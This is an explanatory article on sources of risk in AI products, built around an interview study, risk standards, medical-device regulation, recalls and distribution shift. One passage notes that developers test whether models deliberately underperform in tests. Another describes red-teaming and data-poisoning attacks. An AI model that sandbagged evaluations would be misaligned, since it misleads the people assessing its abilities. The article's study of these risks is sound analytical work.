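# Sources of risk in AI development: novelty, the limits of models and of software verification, complex systems, and human configuration

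## What a source of risk is and where this list comes from

In risk management, a source of risk is anything that can cause harm, alone or together with other things. Risk management means finding these sources in a product or an organisation, estimating how much harm they could do, and deciding how to respond. Engineers have long done this for machinery and medical devices. The practice is newer for products that contain artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the discussion is about one source of risk, a model that gives bad answers because its makers trained it on poor or biased data.

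People who build AI into products can run into problems even when the model is sound. An engineer may approve a machine without knowing that it contains AI. A clinic may use a good model on patients unlike any it was tested on, or give it the wrong job in the clinic's daily work. Software that passed every check on one computer may fail on another. Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024), in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, listed such problems after talking to five people who deal with them at work. The list is good, but the evidence behind it is thin. They also make the large claims that five people are enough to generalise from and that the general frameworks for managing AI risk contain nothing on the list.

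### Risk, hazard and source of risk

*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) presents two definitions of risk from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 31000, the general standard on managing risk, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes unexpected gains as well as missed sales targets. Guide 51, which ISO publishes with its electrical counterpart, the IEC, for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Makers of machinery and medical devices use this second definition.

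ISO's vocabulary of risk terms has separate entries for "risk source" and "hazard". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains the difference. A risk source is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. A hazard is a risk source with a harmful property or state of its own, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Many risk sources have no such property. Ziosi and colleagues mention poor data, a badly specified objective, and confusion about who has the authority to decide.

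In an AI eye-screening system, a camera photographs the back of the eye, software scores each photograph for signs of a disease that can cause blindness, and the clinic refers patients with high scores to a specialist. The voltage inside the camera is a hazard. The photographs used to develop the software can't hurt anyone by themselves. If they all came from one make of camera, though, they can lead to harm in a clinic that uses a different make and whose staff have no reason to suspect the results. The words "in combination" are therefore an important part of the definition when a product contains AI.

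Usage of these terms varies. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) defines a hazard as any underlying cause of a system's failure to maintain its intended function, and includes insufficient documentation among its hazards. In ISO's vocabulary, most of these would be sources of risk and few would be hazards.

### The vocabulary, applied to the eye clinic

The model is the part of the system that scores the photographs. A training program, rather than a person, produced its rules from photographs that doctors had already labelled as healthy or diseased, called the training data. The developers hold back a separate set of labelled photographs, the test data, to measure how well the model scores photographs it wasn't trained on. If the two sets mix, the test score overstates the model's performance on new photographs. Schnitzer and colleagues list this mixing as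 a hazard because the rest of the quality assurance depends on the test.

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. For example, it might require the system to return a result within ten seconds and never file it under the wrong patient. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specified system does what its users need in practice. The eye-screening system could pass verification but fail validation if its specification required a result for every photograph and the nurses needed it to reject blurred ones. Machine learning makes verification harder because there is less written down to check the system against. A programmer writes ordinary software to match a specification, but a trained model's specification is only implicit in the data, as Steimers and Schneider point out.

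A screening test's sensitivity is the share of true cases it detects, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it clears. In an invented example, a clinic uses a system to screen 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. The system flags 90 of the 100 (a sensitivity of 90%) and clears 810 of the 900 healthy people (a specificity of 90%). The clinic therefore refers 180 people, half of whom are ill. A second clinic buys the same system, but only 20 of its 1,000 patients have the disease. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the system flags 18 ill people and 98 healthy ones. Fewer than one referral in six is now a true case, because the disease is rarer among the second clinic's patients.

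Staff can also move the threshold, the score above which the system flags a patient. A lower threshold catches more disease and sends more healthy people to the specialist.

The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, which here is the clinic or the health service that runs it. The developer is often a different organisation. The developer knows what is in the test data and the deployer knows the patients, but there may well be nobody who knows both. For workplace risks, Steimers and Schneider estimate the level of risk from exposure, the chance of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the eye clinic, these are the number of patients the system reads, the rate at which it misses disease, and the chance that somebody catches a miss before the patient loses sight. The deployer controls how many patients the system reads and has much of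 the control over whether misses are caught, which is one reason why a developer cannot determine the system's risk before it is deployed.

### Five hours of conversation

Crabtree and colleagues, whose study appeared in the journal *AI & Society*, spoke to the principal data scientist, the project manager and the director of research at a medium-sized maker of medical devices. They also spoke to a security expert who assesses machine learning in vehicles for a very large electronics company, and to a policy expert who had worked for the MHRA, the British regulator of medical devices. They held five video calls of about an hour each: two with the company, two with the policy expert and one with the security expert. The security expert also supplied documents and later came to a meeting about the results. The researchers said they were interested in risk and let the participants talk, without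 a list of questions.

They acknowledge that they had no strategy for selecting participants. The participants were partners in a research project on the governance of autonomous systems who were willing to speak. Many other partners refused to go on the record. The device company made the researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement and approved their reports of the conversations before use, so outsiders cannot examine the transcripts.

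The phrase "iterable epistopics" comes from ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people keep their own work in order. Harold Garfinkel conceived the field in the 1950s while listening to recordings of jurors, who argued competently about facts and evidence without scientific training. Mike Lynch, who studies scientific practice, later used "epistopic" for a topic of knowledge, such as measurement or proof, treated as something people do in a particular place. Measurement on a building site, for example, is a different activity from measurement in a laboratory. "Iterable" means that a researcher can take the topic to another workplace, look again, and improve the account. An iterable epistopic of risk is therefore a kind of trouble that people have learned to recognise in their jobs and that others can look for elsewhere.

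Crabtree and colleagues sort the sources of risk into four groups. The first is the innovation environment, where people develop the system. It includes novelty, the resulting lack of knowledge among developers and regulators, and the absence of precedents for classifying automated products.

The second group of sources is in the computational system. Even well-made models give poor answers outside the limits they work within, verification checks software separately from the hardware that runs it, and the AI interacts with components built by different teams or suppliers.

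They use "the human system" to mean everything around the machine. Users do unexpected things, and organisations place the machine in workflows that change its performance and add human errors. Customers also want more automation and more accuracy, but the developer cannot always supply both.

The last item on the list is regulation. Many small modifications can add up to a large one, too few people have the technical expertise to certify AI, and the approval process takes developers' time and money.

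That final item shows why the two ISO definitions are worth distinguishing. A slow approval is a risk under ISO 31000 because it threatens the company's objectives, but under Guide 51 it is a risk only if the delay or expense leads to harm, for example because a firm puts off a safety fix. The study mixes the two senses, so a development team that copies the list into a safety file should separate the two kinds of risk.

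Crabtree and colleagues see software as common to all four groups. Regulators wrote the existing device rules mainly with hardware in mind, but software can now be part of a device or a device in its own right.

### What five people can establish

Crabtree and colleagues anticipate the objection that five people in three organisations are too few. They reply that sample size is the wrong test for a qualitative study, which should be judged by whether it finds something new and useful that applies beyond its setting. They cite small studies that informed the design of technology, including one based on eight hours of observing a family's day out and an influential Xerox paper based on two minutes of data from two people. (Crabtree is an author of three of the four precedents they describe.) They also argue that the risks are features of organisations, not the opinions of five individuals,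 and that it is "impossible to imagine" that only these participants face them.

The argument about organisations is the better one. A device company has to classify its product, buy parts from suppliers and satisfy a regulator, whoever works there, and so do its competitors. It is therefore reasonable to expect the same troubles among makers of regulated devices. The inference is weaker for a firm that sells a writing assistant and needs no certificate. The precedents help less because a designer who takes a good idea from two minutes of observation can build the thing and see whether people like it, while a list of risks can't be tested so quickly.

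One credible case is enough to show that a problem can happen, and the study has several. It cannot show how often these problems happen, how much harm they do, or how they rank. Crabtree and colleagues still call novelty the "foremost" source of risk and suggest, based on one security expert's account, that the scale of connected systems may be the most significant risk of all.

Five people cannot supply a complete list of sources of risk, and Crabtree and colleagues do not claim that theirs is complete. Suppose that one practitioner in ten has met some further source of risk. The probability that five practitioners picked at random would all have missed it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Crabtree and colleagues did not pick at random, and three of the five worked for one company.

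The study's method also differs from its tradition. Ethnomethodologists highly value the details of work as people do it, but this study relies on what people said on video calls about their own work and, in places, about the work of others. For example, the story of safety engineers who did not know that their braking system used machine learning comes from the security expert who had interviewed them.

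### Whether general frameworks leave these risks out

Crabtree and colleagues use "general calculus" to mean the impact assessments, ethical principles, standards and regulations that apply across many kinds of AI. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, none of the risks they found appear in these frameworks, because the frameworks address established risks while practitioners work at the edge of current knowledge.

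The claim is wrong as stated, because Steimers and Schneider, at the German social accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, had published a general taxonomy two years earlier. It has eight sources of risk: fairness, privacy, the degree of automation and control, the complexity of the task and its environment, transparency, security, hardware, and technological maturity. The entry on maturity describes new technologies whose risks are "still unknown or difficult to assess", which is close to what the 2024 study means by novelty. Steimers and Schneider add that people grow careless with technologies they have used for a long time, a point that did not come up in the interviews. The entry on complexity covers models used in conditions outside their specification. One example is a model built to find people in photographs on social networks, which may fail to recognise workers in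 protective equipment.

Steimers and Schneider first compiled their taxonomy from research literature and from work on quality assurance and certification. They then checked whether it would have exposed the technical faults behind a number of fatal accidents. It did not cover some of those faults, which began in weak hardware, so they added hardware as a source of risk.

The international standard on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894:2023, has a similar list in its Annex B. Ziosi and colleagues summarize it as environmental complexity, hardware and life-cycle issues, lack of transparency, and technological readiness for a given application. The annex and the German taxonomy agree partly because Steimers and Schneider compared their draft with work under way in the ISO/IEC committee on AI. In 2023, Schnitzer and colleagues published a list of 24 items that begins with an inadequate description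 of the operating environment and an inappropriate degree of automation. The study's own text also weakens the claim, since it reports that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to consider the user and the environment of use, and that American, Canadian and British regulators had asked in 2021 for monitoring of drift in the data.

A narrower version of the claim holds. The general lists have headings for much of what practitioners describe, but little on how the problems arise inside an organisation. Technological maturity describes the technology, and neither Steimers and Schneider nor Schnitzer and colleagues ask whether the person who signs the safety form knows that the technology is present. Both lists mention automation, and Steimers and Schneider warn that human supervisors introduce slow reactions and misunderstandings of their own. The device company found in practice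 that a model's place in a chain of human readers changes the sensitivity of the whole chain, but neither list covers this. Both lists also omit the pressure from customers who want fewer cases handed back to them, and the effect of one fault appearing at once in a great many connected machines.

The largest catalogue available, the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), does not settle the matter. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extracts 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It places 62% of the risks after deployment and 13% before it, and finds that the average framework covers 8 of its 24 subdomains. Risks from several AI systems acting on one another, the closest category to the interaction of components, appear in 7% of frameworks. These percentages measure what people wrote about, not how likely or severe the risks are. Slattery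 and colleagues also left out documents that discuss sources of risk at a high level of abstraction, documents about the process of assessing risk, and taxonomies for a single sector. Workflow and configuration would appear in exactly those documents, so a gap in the repository is weak evidence of a gap in the literature.

### Where developers look

Listing a source of risk in a framework does nothing if developers overlook it. Ziosi and colleagues, who reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management for general-purpose AI, find that many leading developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, such as helping with weapons or AI research, and what it tends to do, such as deliberately underperforming in tests. The frameworks give less systematic attention to what the surrounding product allows the model to do and to the context of its use. In the reviewers' judgement,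 this can hide how configuration, forms of access and integration affect risk in the real world. Their evidence for "many" is narrow, since they cite 2025 documents from only two firms, Anthropic and OpenAI. The finding also may not apply to a maker of eye-screening devices, which works under different rules.

Crabtree and colleagues classify the neglect of configuration and context as a shortcoming in implementation, their category for problems that persist even though people appear to agree on what should be done. European Commission guidance from 2025 already lists configurations and context as sources of risk, and American guidance on generative AI lists human behaviour. On this evidence, they were right that these sources are neglected but wrong to blame the neglect on gaps in the frameworks.

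Established techniques for finding sources of risk can cover configuration if a team chooses to apply them to it. In a hazard and operability study, the team uses guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to identify possible deviations in a system and asks what each would cause. For the eye clinic, these deviations include more light in the photograph, less time per patient, and no patient number on the file. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team considers how each part of the system could fail, and with a fishbone diagram it works backwards from an unwanted event to its possible causes. Ziosi and colleagues warn that engineers devised such methods for bounded systems with predictable behaviour, and that they work less well when many parts affect one another in non-linear ways. They also cite Koessler and Schuett's caution that a ready-made taxonomy can give a false impression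 of completeness.

With that caution, the study's list converts into questions that a team can work through. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Source of risk | Question for the development team | In the eye clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | What is new in this system, and does the person who signs for it know? | The safety form does not mention machine learning |
| Limits of the model | For which users, inputs and surroundings is there evidence that the answers hold? | Every training photograph came from one make of camera |
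| Limits of software verification | What did the proofs and tests leave out, including the hardware? | The tests ran on a workstation, and the clinic uses a tablet |
| The rest of the system | What happens when another component fails, changes or conflicts with the model? | A camera update starts to compress the photographs |
| Human configuration | Who chooses the threshold, the workflow and the permissions, and what does each choice do to the errors? | The clinic moves the system from second reader to first |
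| Regulation and change | When do small updates add up to a different product? | A year of minor fixes alters which patients the system flags |

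## Finding out what is new in the system and who knows about it

An engineer who signs off a braking system knows that a court may ask about the signature after an accident. The security expert told Crabtree and colleagues about braking engineers whose view was, "There is no machine learning on my vehicle." The system they had signed off had between 18 and 23 sensors, each with machine learning added to it.

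The study reports no accident and doesn't explain why the engineers were unaware of the machine learning. One plausible explanation is that it came inside sensors from suppliers. An engineer who believes a sensor follows fixed rules might check it at a few speeds and temperatures and assume it behaves smoothly in between. If the sensor contains a model, that assumption needs separate evidence, but engineers who don't know about the model have no reason to look for that evidence or to ask how the model affects steering or acceleration.

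### Listing the models

The simplest remedy is a list of every model in the product, with its supplier and its effect. Many software makers already keep a similar list, called a software bill of materials (SBOM), of the components in a program and the components inside those. The current general guidance is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies abroad. It calls for a new SBOM with each version of the software. Where information is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. The guidance also covers AI software but adds no entries specific to AI.

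*Software Bill of Materials for AI* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026), published in May 2026, recommends recording each model's producer, version, known limitations and lineage, meaning any earlier model the producer made it from. It also recommends recording a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the model's file. If a supplier changes the model without telling anyone, the new file's hash won't match the one on record. The recommendations are voluntary, and the group warns that a bill of materials is not sufficient by itself and needs to feed into tools that track security flaws.

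Both documents serve security teams, who need to know whether they own a component with a newly discovered flaw. A safety engineer needs to know what happens to the brakes when the component gives a wrong answer. The G7 list covers how data flows between components and the type of application, but it has no separate entry for the consequences of an error. The group considered an entry for how much the system decides by itself but left it out, noting that countries may deal with the matter differently, including through safety rules. A development team therefore has to add its own columns, as in this invented list for the eye clinic.

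| Model | Supplier | What it decides | If it is wrong | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease grader | The developer | Whether to flag the patient | The clinic misses disease or refers a healthy person | Developer and clinic |
| Blur check | The developer | Whether to accept the photograph | The grader scores a photograph it cannot read | Developer |
| Noise filter inside the camera | The camera maker | Which specks to remove | A small sign of disease disappears before grading | Camera maker |

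A team that listed only the models it had trained itself would miss the noise filter. To find such components, the team can ask each supplier whether any part of the product learned its behaviour from data, and record "unknown" where the supplier can't answer. CISA also mentions tools that analyse finished software and can detect components missing from the bill of materials. Whoever signs the safety form should then explain the list to somebody else, since the braking engineers could have had a perfect inventory and never opened the file. If a component that can stop the car is marked "unknown", that is a reason not to sign.

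Suppliers' public documents will often leave the important columns empty. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a program to build a bill of materials for each of 97,940 models from their pages on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models. The sample included only models with more than 100 downloads. Every bill had its required fields, but those cover little more than the model's identity. The program often left other fields thin or blank, including those for limitations and safety risks. It could only report what it could extract from public pages, and a paying customer can demand more in a contract. The results are still a fair guide to what a team gets if it downloads a model without asking anyone for more information.

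### Looking for a precedent

Once the team knows what each model does, it can look for a similar product that a regulator has already accepted. In Britain, the maker of a medical device writes a statement of intended use and assigns the device a class, from 1 for low risk to 3 for high risk. The device then goes through assessment and certification. Crabtree and colleagues point out that this process relies on precedent, because people recognise the risks of a class from the devices already in it.

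The American system makes the comparison more explicit. Under the 510(k) route, the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety. This saves much repeated work when the new product is only a small improvement on an existing one, such as a slightly better thermometer.

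Neither system handles automation well. The former MHRA policy expert told Crabtree and colleagues that the British classification rules hardly mention it, beyond broad ideas such as whether a device informs treatment or drives it. He contrasted a machine that in effect tells the doctor, "I think you should do this, you press the button," with one that says it will press the button itself unless the doctor objects.

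The two machines could contain the same model and still cause different harm. Suppose the model recommends treatments for 1,000 patients and is wrong about 10 of them. The doctor has time to read 800 of the recommendations and catches every error in those, but 2 of the errors are among the 200 she doesn't read. If she has to press the button, treatment is delayed for all 200 of those patients, including the 198 whose recommendations were right. If the machine goes ahead unless she objects, those 198 get the right treatment on time and 2 get the wrong one. Which machine is safer depends on the treatment and on how dangerous a delay is. A classification based on what the device recommends would put both machines in the same category.

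A precedent can also be legally valid but technically misleading, because the earlier device need not contain a model at all. Engineers met a similar problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they moved from fixed controllers, such as thermostats, to adaptive ones that adjust their own settings. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes the resulting failure, called bursting. An adaptive controller uses the machinery's signals to estimate how it responds. When the machinery runs smoothly, the signals vary too little for good estimates, and the controller's settings slowly drift. Eventually the machinery starts to swing back and forth. These swings vary the signals enough for the controller to correct its settings, and the system becomes stable again. Fixed controllers had never done this, so experience with them gave no warning. Designers could not have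 predicted the fault because it appeared only when the controller ran real machinery.

### Setting a minimum without a precedent

If there is no earlier device, nobody has settled what accuracy is good enough. The device company's principal data scientist said that he then has to find another way to decide, and that the regulator may have an opinion on whether he did so fairly. Crabtree and colleagues' interviewees described a few ways of doing this.

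The company can bring well-known experts together and ask them how accurate the system must be, at minimum, to be viable. This is quick, and experts can consider factors that are hard to measure, such as how fast a disease progresses. But because the company picks the experts, it has to persuade the regulator that they were the right people.

A human benchmark, which a professional body may set, requires the machine to do at least as well as the people who do the job now. It is useful because it relates directly to the care patients would get without the machine, but it depends heavily on which people the team chooses. A machine that equals the average family doctor at reading eye photographs may be far worse than a specialist. The comparison is also fair only if the machine and the doctors read the same photographs.

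Sometimes the private body that certifies the device isn't satisfied with in-house studies and wants to see the product used with real patients. The maker then needs a clinical investigation, and the MHRA has to approve the protocol, whatever the device's class. This is the slowest and most expensive option, but it can expose problems that never appear in stored photographs. The team still needs to use a panel or a benchmark to set the minimum acceptable result before the results arrive.

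Suppose that a panel sets a floor of 85% for the eye system's sensitivity. In an invented trial, the system detects 180 of 200 diseased cases, which is 90%. Another 200 cases would give a slightly different figure, so the team calculates a 95% confidence interval, using a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95% of repeated trials. Wilson's formula, a standard choice for proportions, gives the two ends of the range as

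(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured share (0.90), n is the number of diseased cases (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The range runs from 85.1% to 93.4%, so the system only just meets the 85% floor. With one more missed case, the lower end would be 84.5% and the system would fail. The more cautious "exact" method puts the lower end for 180 detected cases just below 85%, so the team should choose its method before it sees the data. A trial with 400 diseased cases and the same 90% would raise the lower end to 86.7%, but in a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, that would mean recruiting about 4,000 people.

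The FDA has a separate authorisation route, called De Novo, for kinds of device that have no earlier equivalent. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the FDA authorised the eye-screening system IDx-DR through this route in April 2018, as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. "Autonomous" here means that no doctor reviews the photographs at the point of care. Later devices can use a device authorised this way as their precedent.

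*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports a trial of IDx-DR that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics and compared the system's results with those of a specialist reading centre. The researchers had set floors in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the system reached 87.2% and 90.7%. But only 198 participants had the disease, and the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the data were also compatible with a true sensitivity below the floor. IDx-DR would have failed the stricter rule in the invented example, which requires the lower end of the interval to clear 85%. A floor is therefore ambiguous until the team has written down whether it applies to the measured figure or to the lower end of the interval.

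### What recalls reveal later

If a team brings a device to market without knowing enough about it, some of its faults should later lead to recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 devices the agency had cleared. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share that earlier research had found for 510(k) devices in general.

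Nearly all the devices had been cleared through 510(k), which does not require tests that follow patients forward in time. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. It's also possible that these companies' products have more users, and so more people who could notice a fault.

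These numbers are weaker evidence about missing knowledge than they look. One device can have several recalls, and those in the study averaged three each, so a few products with many recalls can strongly affect the 43% figure. Devices with "no reported validation" had none in the FDA's public summary, but the company may still have done some. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they missed software fixes that nobody labelled as recalls, and that they could not follow the newest devices for long. A diagnostic error may also come from a faulty sensor or an ordinary programming mistake rather than a model. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures.

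A newer count found a smaller effect. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found recalls for 43 (4.8%), with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of recall of devices with published studies. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference or a slightly lower risk. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information is associated with a higher chance of recall, but the interval is too wide to support so firm a conclusion. Their estimate for devices with reports of incorrect use was higher, at 3.33, but even less certain (0.97 to 10.71).

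Together, the two studies give reason to suspect that thin evidence before launch leads to more recalls, but they don't establish it. Neither can show how many recalls began with someone not knowing what was in the device.

### Unknown risks in general-purpose models

An eye-screening system has one job, and a panel can debate how well it must do that job. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about medicine. Neither the model's developer nor a team that builds a product on it can list everything it can do, though the team can list the model itself in the inventory. Developers use evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to look for dangerous abilities.

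*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but never an upper one. A model that completes a task is able to do it, but one that fails may have been given poor instructions or the wrong tools. In one test of whether models can exploit security flaws, GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of flaw in which a program writes data outside the memory reserved for it. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

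Those researchers at least knew which ability they were looking for, but nobody writes a test for an ability that hasn't occurred to anyone. Barnett and Thiergart give the hypothetical example of a language model that also learned from genetic data and might notice biological threats that people would miss. Their case is mostly argument, not measurement. They accept that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of misuse if the evaluators were better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses. When many serious, well-equipped attempts to find an ability fail, a developer should be somewhat more confident that the ability is absent, but no more confident about abilities that nobody tested for.

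The obvious response is to pay some testers to work without a list. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and in open-ended red-teaming they look for new kinds of problem as well as new examples of familiar ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. On whether they commit to looking for new kinds of risk, every developer scored between 0 and 10%, where 0 means the policy doesn't mention it and 10% means it barely does. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks", but none described a process for finding them.

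Low scores were common, and the highest overall was 34%. Stelling and colleagues drew their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they describe it as aspirational. They read only the policies, so a developer may do more than its score reflects. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 publication but received no credit for it. Anthropic has also since replaced the policy they assessed, in February 2026. The scores therefore measure what developers have promised in public, which is still what a customer must rely on when choosing a model.

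A product team can do some of this work itself, within the narrower range of things its product allows. The security expert in the Crabtree study, whose job is to attack systems by corrupting the data they learn from or changing their surroundings, reported that it was quite easy to push them outside the margin of error their designers had assumed. Testers' findings must reach the people who assess the risks, but all 12 developers again scored 10% or less, this time for committing to use red-teaming results in their models of how harm could occur. A small team can record each finding directly in the inventory, next to the component that caused it and the name of the person who signs for it.

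## Establishing where the model's answers can be relied on

Suppose a researcher measures children aged 2 to 12 and finds that they grow about 6 centimetres a year, from 86 centimetres at age 2 to 146 at age 12 (round figures, for illustration). A straight line fits the measurements well: height = 86 + 6 × (age − 2). It gives 119 centimetres for a child of seven and a half, which is sensible even if the sample included nobody of that age, but it gives 254 centimetres for a woman of 30. The researcher drew the line correctly, but people stop growing in their teens, and measurements from ages 2 to 12 don't show this.

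An estimate within the range of the data is an interpolation, and an estimate beyond it is an extrapolation. The device company's project manager told Crabtree and colleagues that this difference needs as much care in machine learning as in older statistics. Outside certain bounds, she said, "it's either nonsense or the accuracy just reduces considerably." The formula for height calculates 254 the same way it calculates 119, so the user gets no warning that 254 is an extrapolation.

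### Why nearly every new photograph is an extrapolation

Age is a single number, so its range is easy to see. A photograph consists of millions of numbers, and researchers usually define the range of such data as its convex hull. The hull of one variable runs from the smallest value to the largest. The hull of two variables is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the data points, if each point is a pin on a board. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 variables, new data almost never fall inside the hull.

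A simplified calculation shows why. With 1,000 training photographs, each described by 1,000 unrelated measurements, the chance that a new photograph falls above the highest value or below the lowest on any given measurement is 2 in 1,001. The chance that it stays within the range on all 1,000 measurements is (999/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, about 14%. Even then it may be outside the hull, just as a point in the corner of the board can be outside the rubber band.

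Collecting more data helps very slowly. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions. When d is large, a new point will almost certainly fall inside the hull of the existing points if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is roughly 11 trillion points.

Real photographs are more orderly than random points, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. A trained network summarised each image as 512 numbers. When they used 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Yet networks like this one classify such images well. They conclude that an image's position inside or outside the hull does not predict whether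 a model will be right. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that models of high-dimensional data have to extrapolate even when the new data come from the same source as the training data.

They are right about the hull, but the project manager's warning still applies in another form. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds that test images lie outside the hull, and describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". Both the distance and the direction of an input's move outside the hull matter. A new photograph from the same camera may be just outside the hull, while one from a different camera, with a thumb across the lens, may be far outside it.

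Mathematicians can sometimes prove that extrapolation is safe. *Into the danger zone* (2026) does this for certain classes of function, with limits on how far new inputs may lie from the data. With one variable, the error shrinks exponentially within the range of the data as the approximation gets finer, but at a much slower, polynomial rate outside it. With infinitely many variables, the rate is polynomial even within that range, so extrapolation worsens it less. These proofs apply only if the true relationship belongs to the right class, and nobody can confirm that for the relationship between a photograph and an eye disease.

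A development team therefore has to test the model to find out where its answers are reliable. If the team tests it on photographs from the clinics that will use it, the results apply to further photographs of the same kind, whether or not they fall inside the hull. The results are less informative when the data in use differ from the test data, a difference called distribution shift.

### The same model in a different clinic

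Distribution shift can lower a model's accuracy even when every new case resembles one in the test data. In an invented example, a model is right for 57% of a group that makes up 5% of the test patients, and for 97% of the other patients. Its overall test accuracy is high, at 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 57% = 95%. At a second clinic, which sees the same kinds of patients, the weaker group makes up 40% of the total, and the same model's accuracy is 0.60 × 97% + 0.40 × 57% = 81%.

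Shift can also come from the equipment, such as a new camera that shows colours differently, or from a change in how doctors define the disease. The accuracy in each group might then change too, and the team couldn't calculate the result from the old figures.

The first step is to write down the conditions under which there is evidence that the model's answers are reliable. Steimers and Schneider start their risk assessment with the system's exact purpose and limits. They warn that AI often works in surroundings whose boundaries nobody can fully define, so the list should also include what the team doesn't know. An invented list for the eye-screening system might begin like this:

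| Condition | What the team has tested | Untested or known to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with diabetes, aged 30 to 80 | Children |
| Camera | One make, with its standard settings | Every other make |
| Photograph | Sharp, with the whole retina visible | Dust on the lens, movement, an eyelid in the way |
| Operator | Nurses who have had a day's training | Untrained staff |

The entries for photographs come from the device company's experience. Its principal data scientist told Crabtree and colleagues that customers use the devices in different ways, and that their images contain dust, blur from people who can't hold still, and stray body parts that were absent from the training data. The director of research wanted to know whether a speck of dust would lead the model to mistake it for disease or to miss disease behind it. A team can find out by photographing the same eyes with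 a clean lens and a dusty one and counting both kinds of error.

The director also mentioned pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin. During the pandemic, doctors learned that they were less accurate on darker skin. A model that learns from their readings will learn the same fault. Testing the model by skin tone may not reveal it, because if the correct answers in the test data come from the same oximeters, the model will agree with them and appear accurate for everybody. The team needs a more reliable measurement for comparison, such as one from a blood sample.

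### Testing by group and by site

A model can have a good overall score and still do badly on one group, so the team should report sensitivity and specificity separately for each group and each site. This takes more data than many teams expect. A group that makes up 5% of 1,000 test cases has only 50. If the model gets 47 of those right (94%), the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 98%, so the model could be doing as well on this group as on the others, or much worse. The team therefore has to collect extra cases from small groups.

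A well-known test of a model at a new site involved sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital records software, released a model that warned staff about patients likely to develop sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis.

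*External Validation* reports that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors hadn't treated with antibiotics in time.

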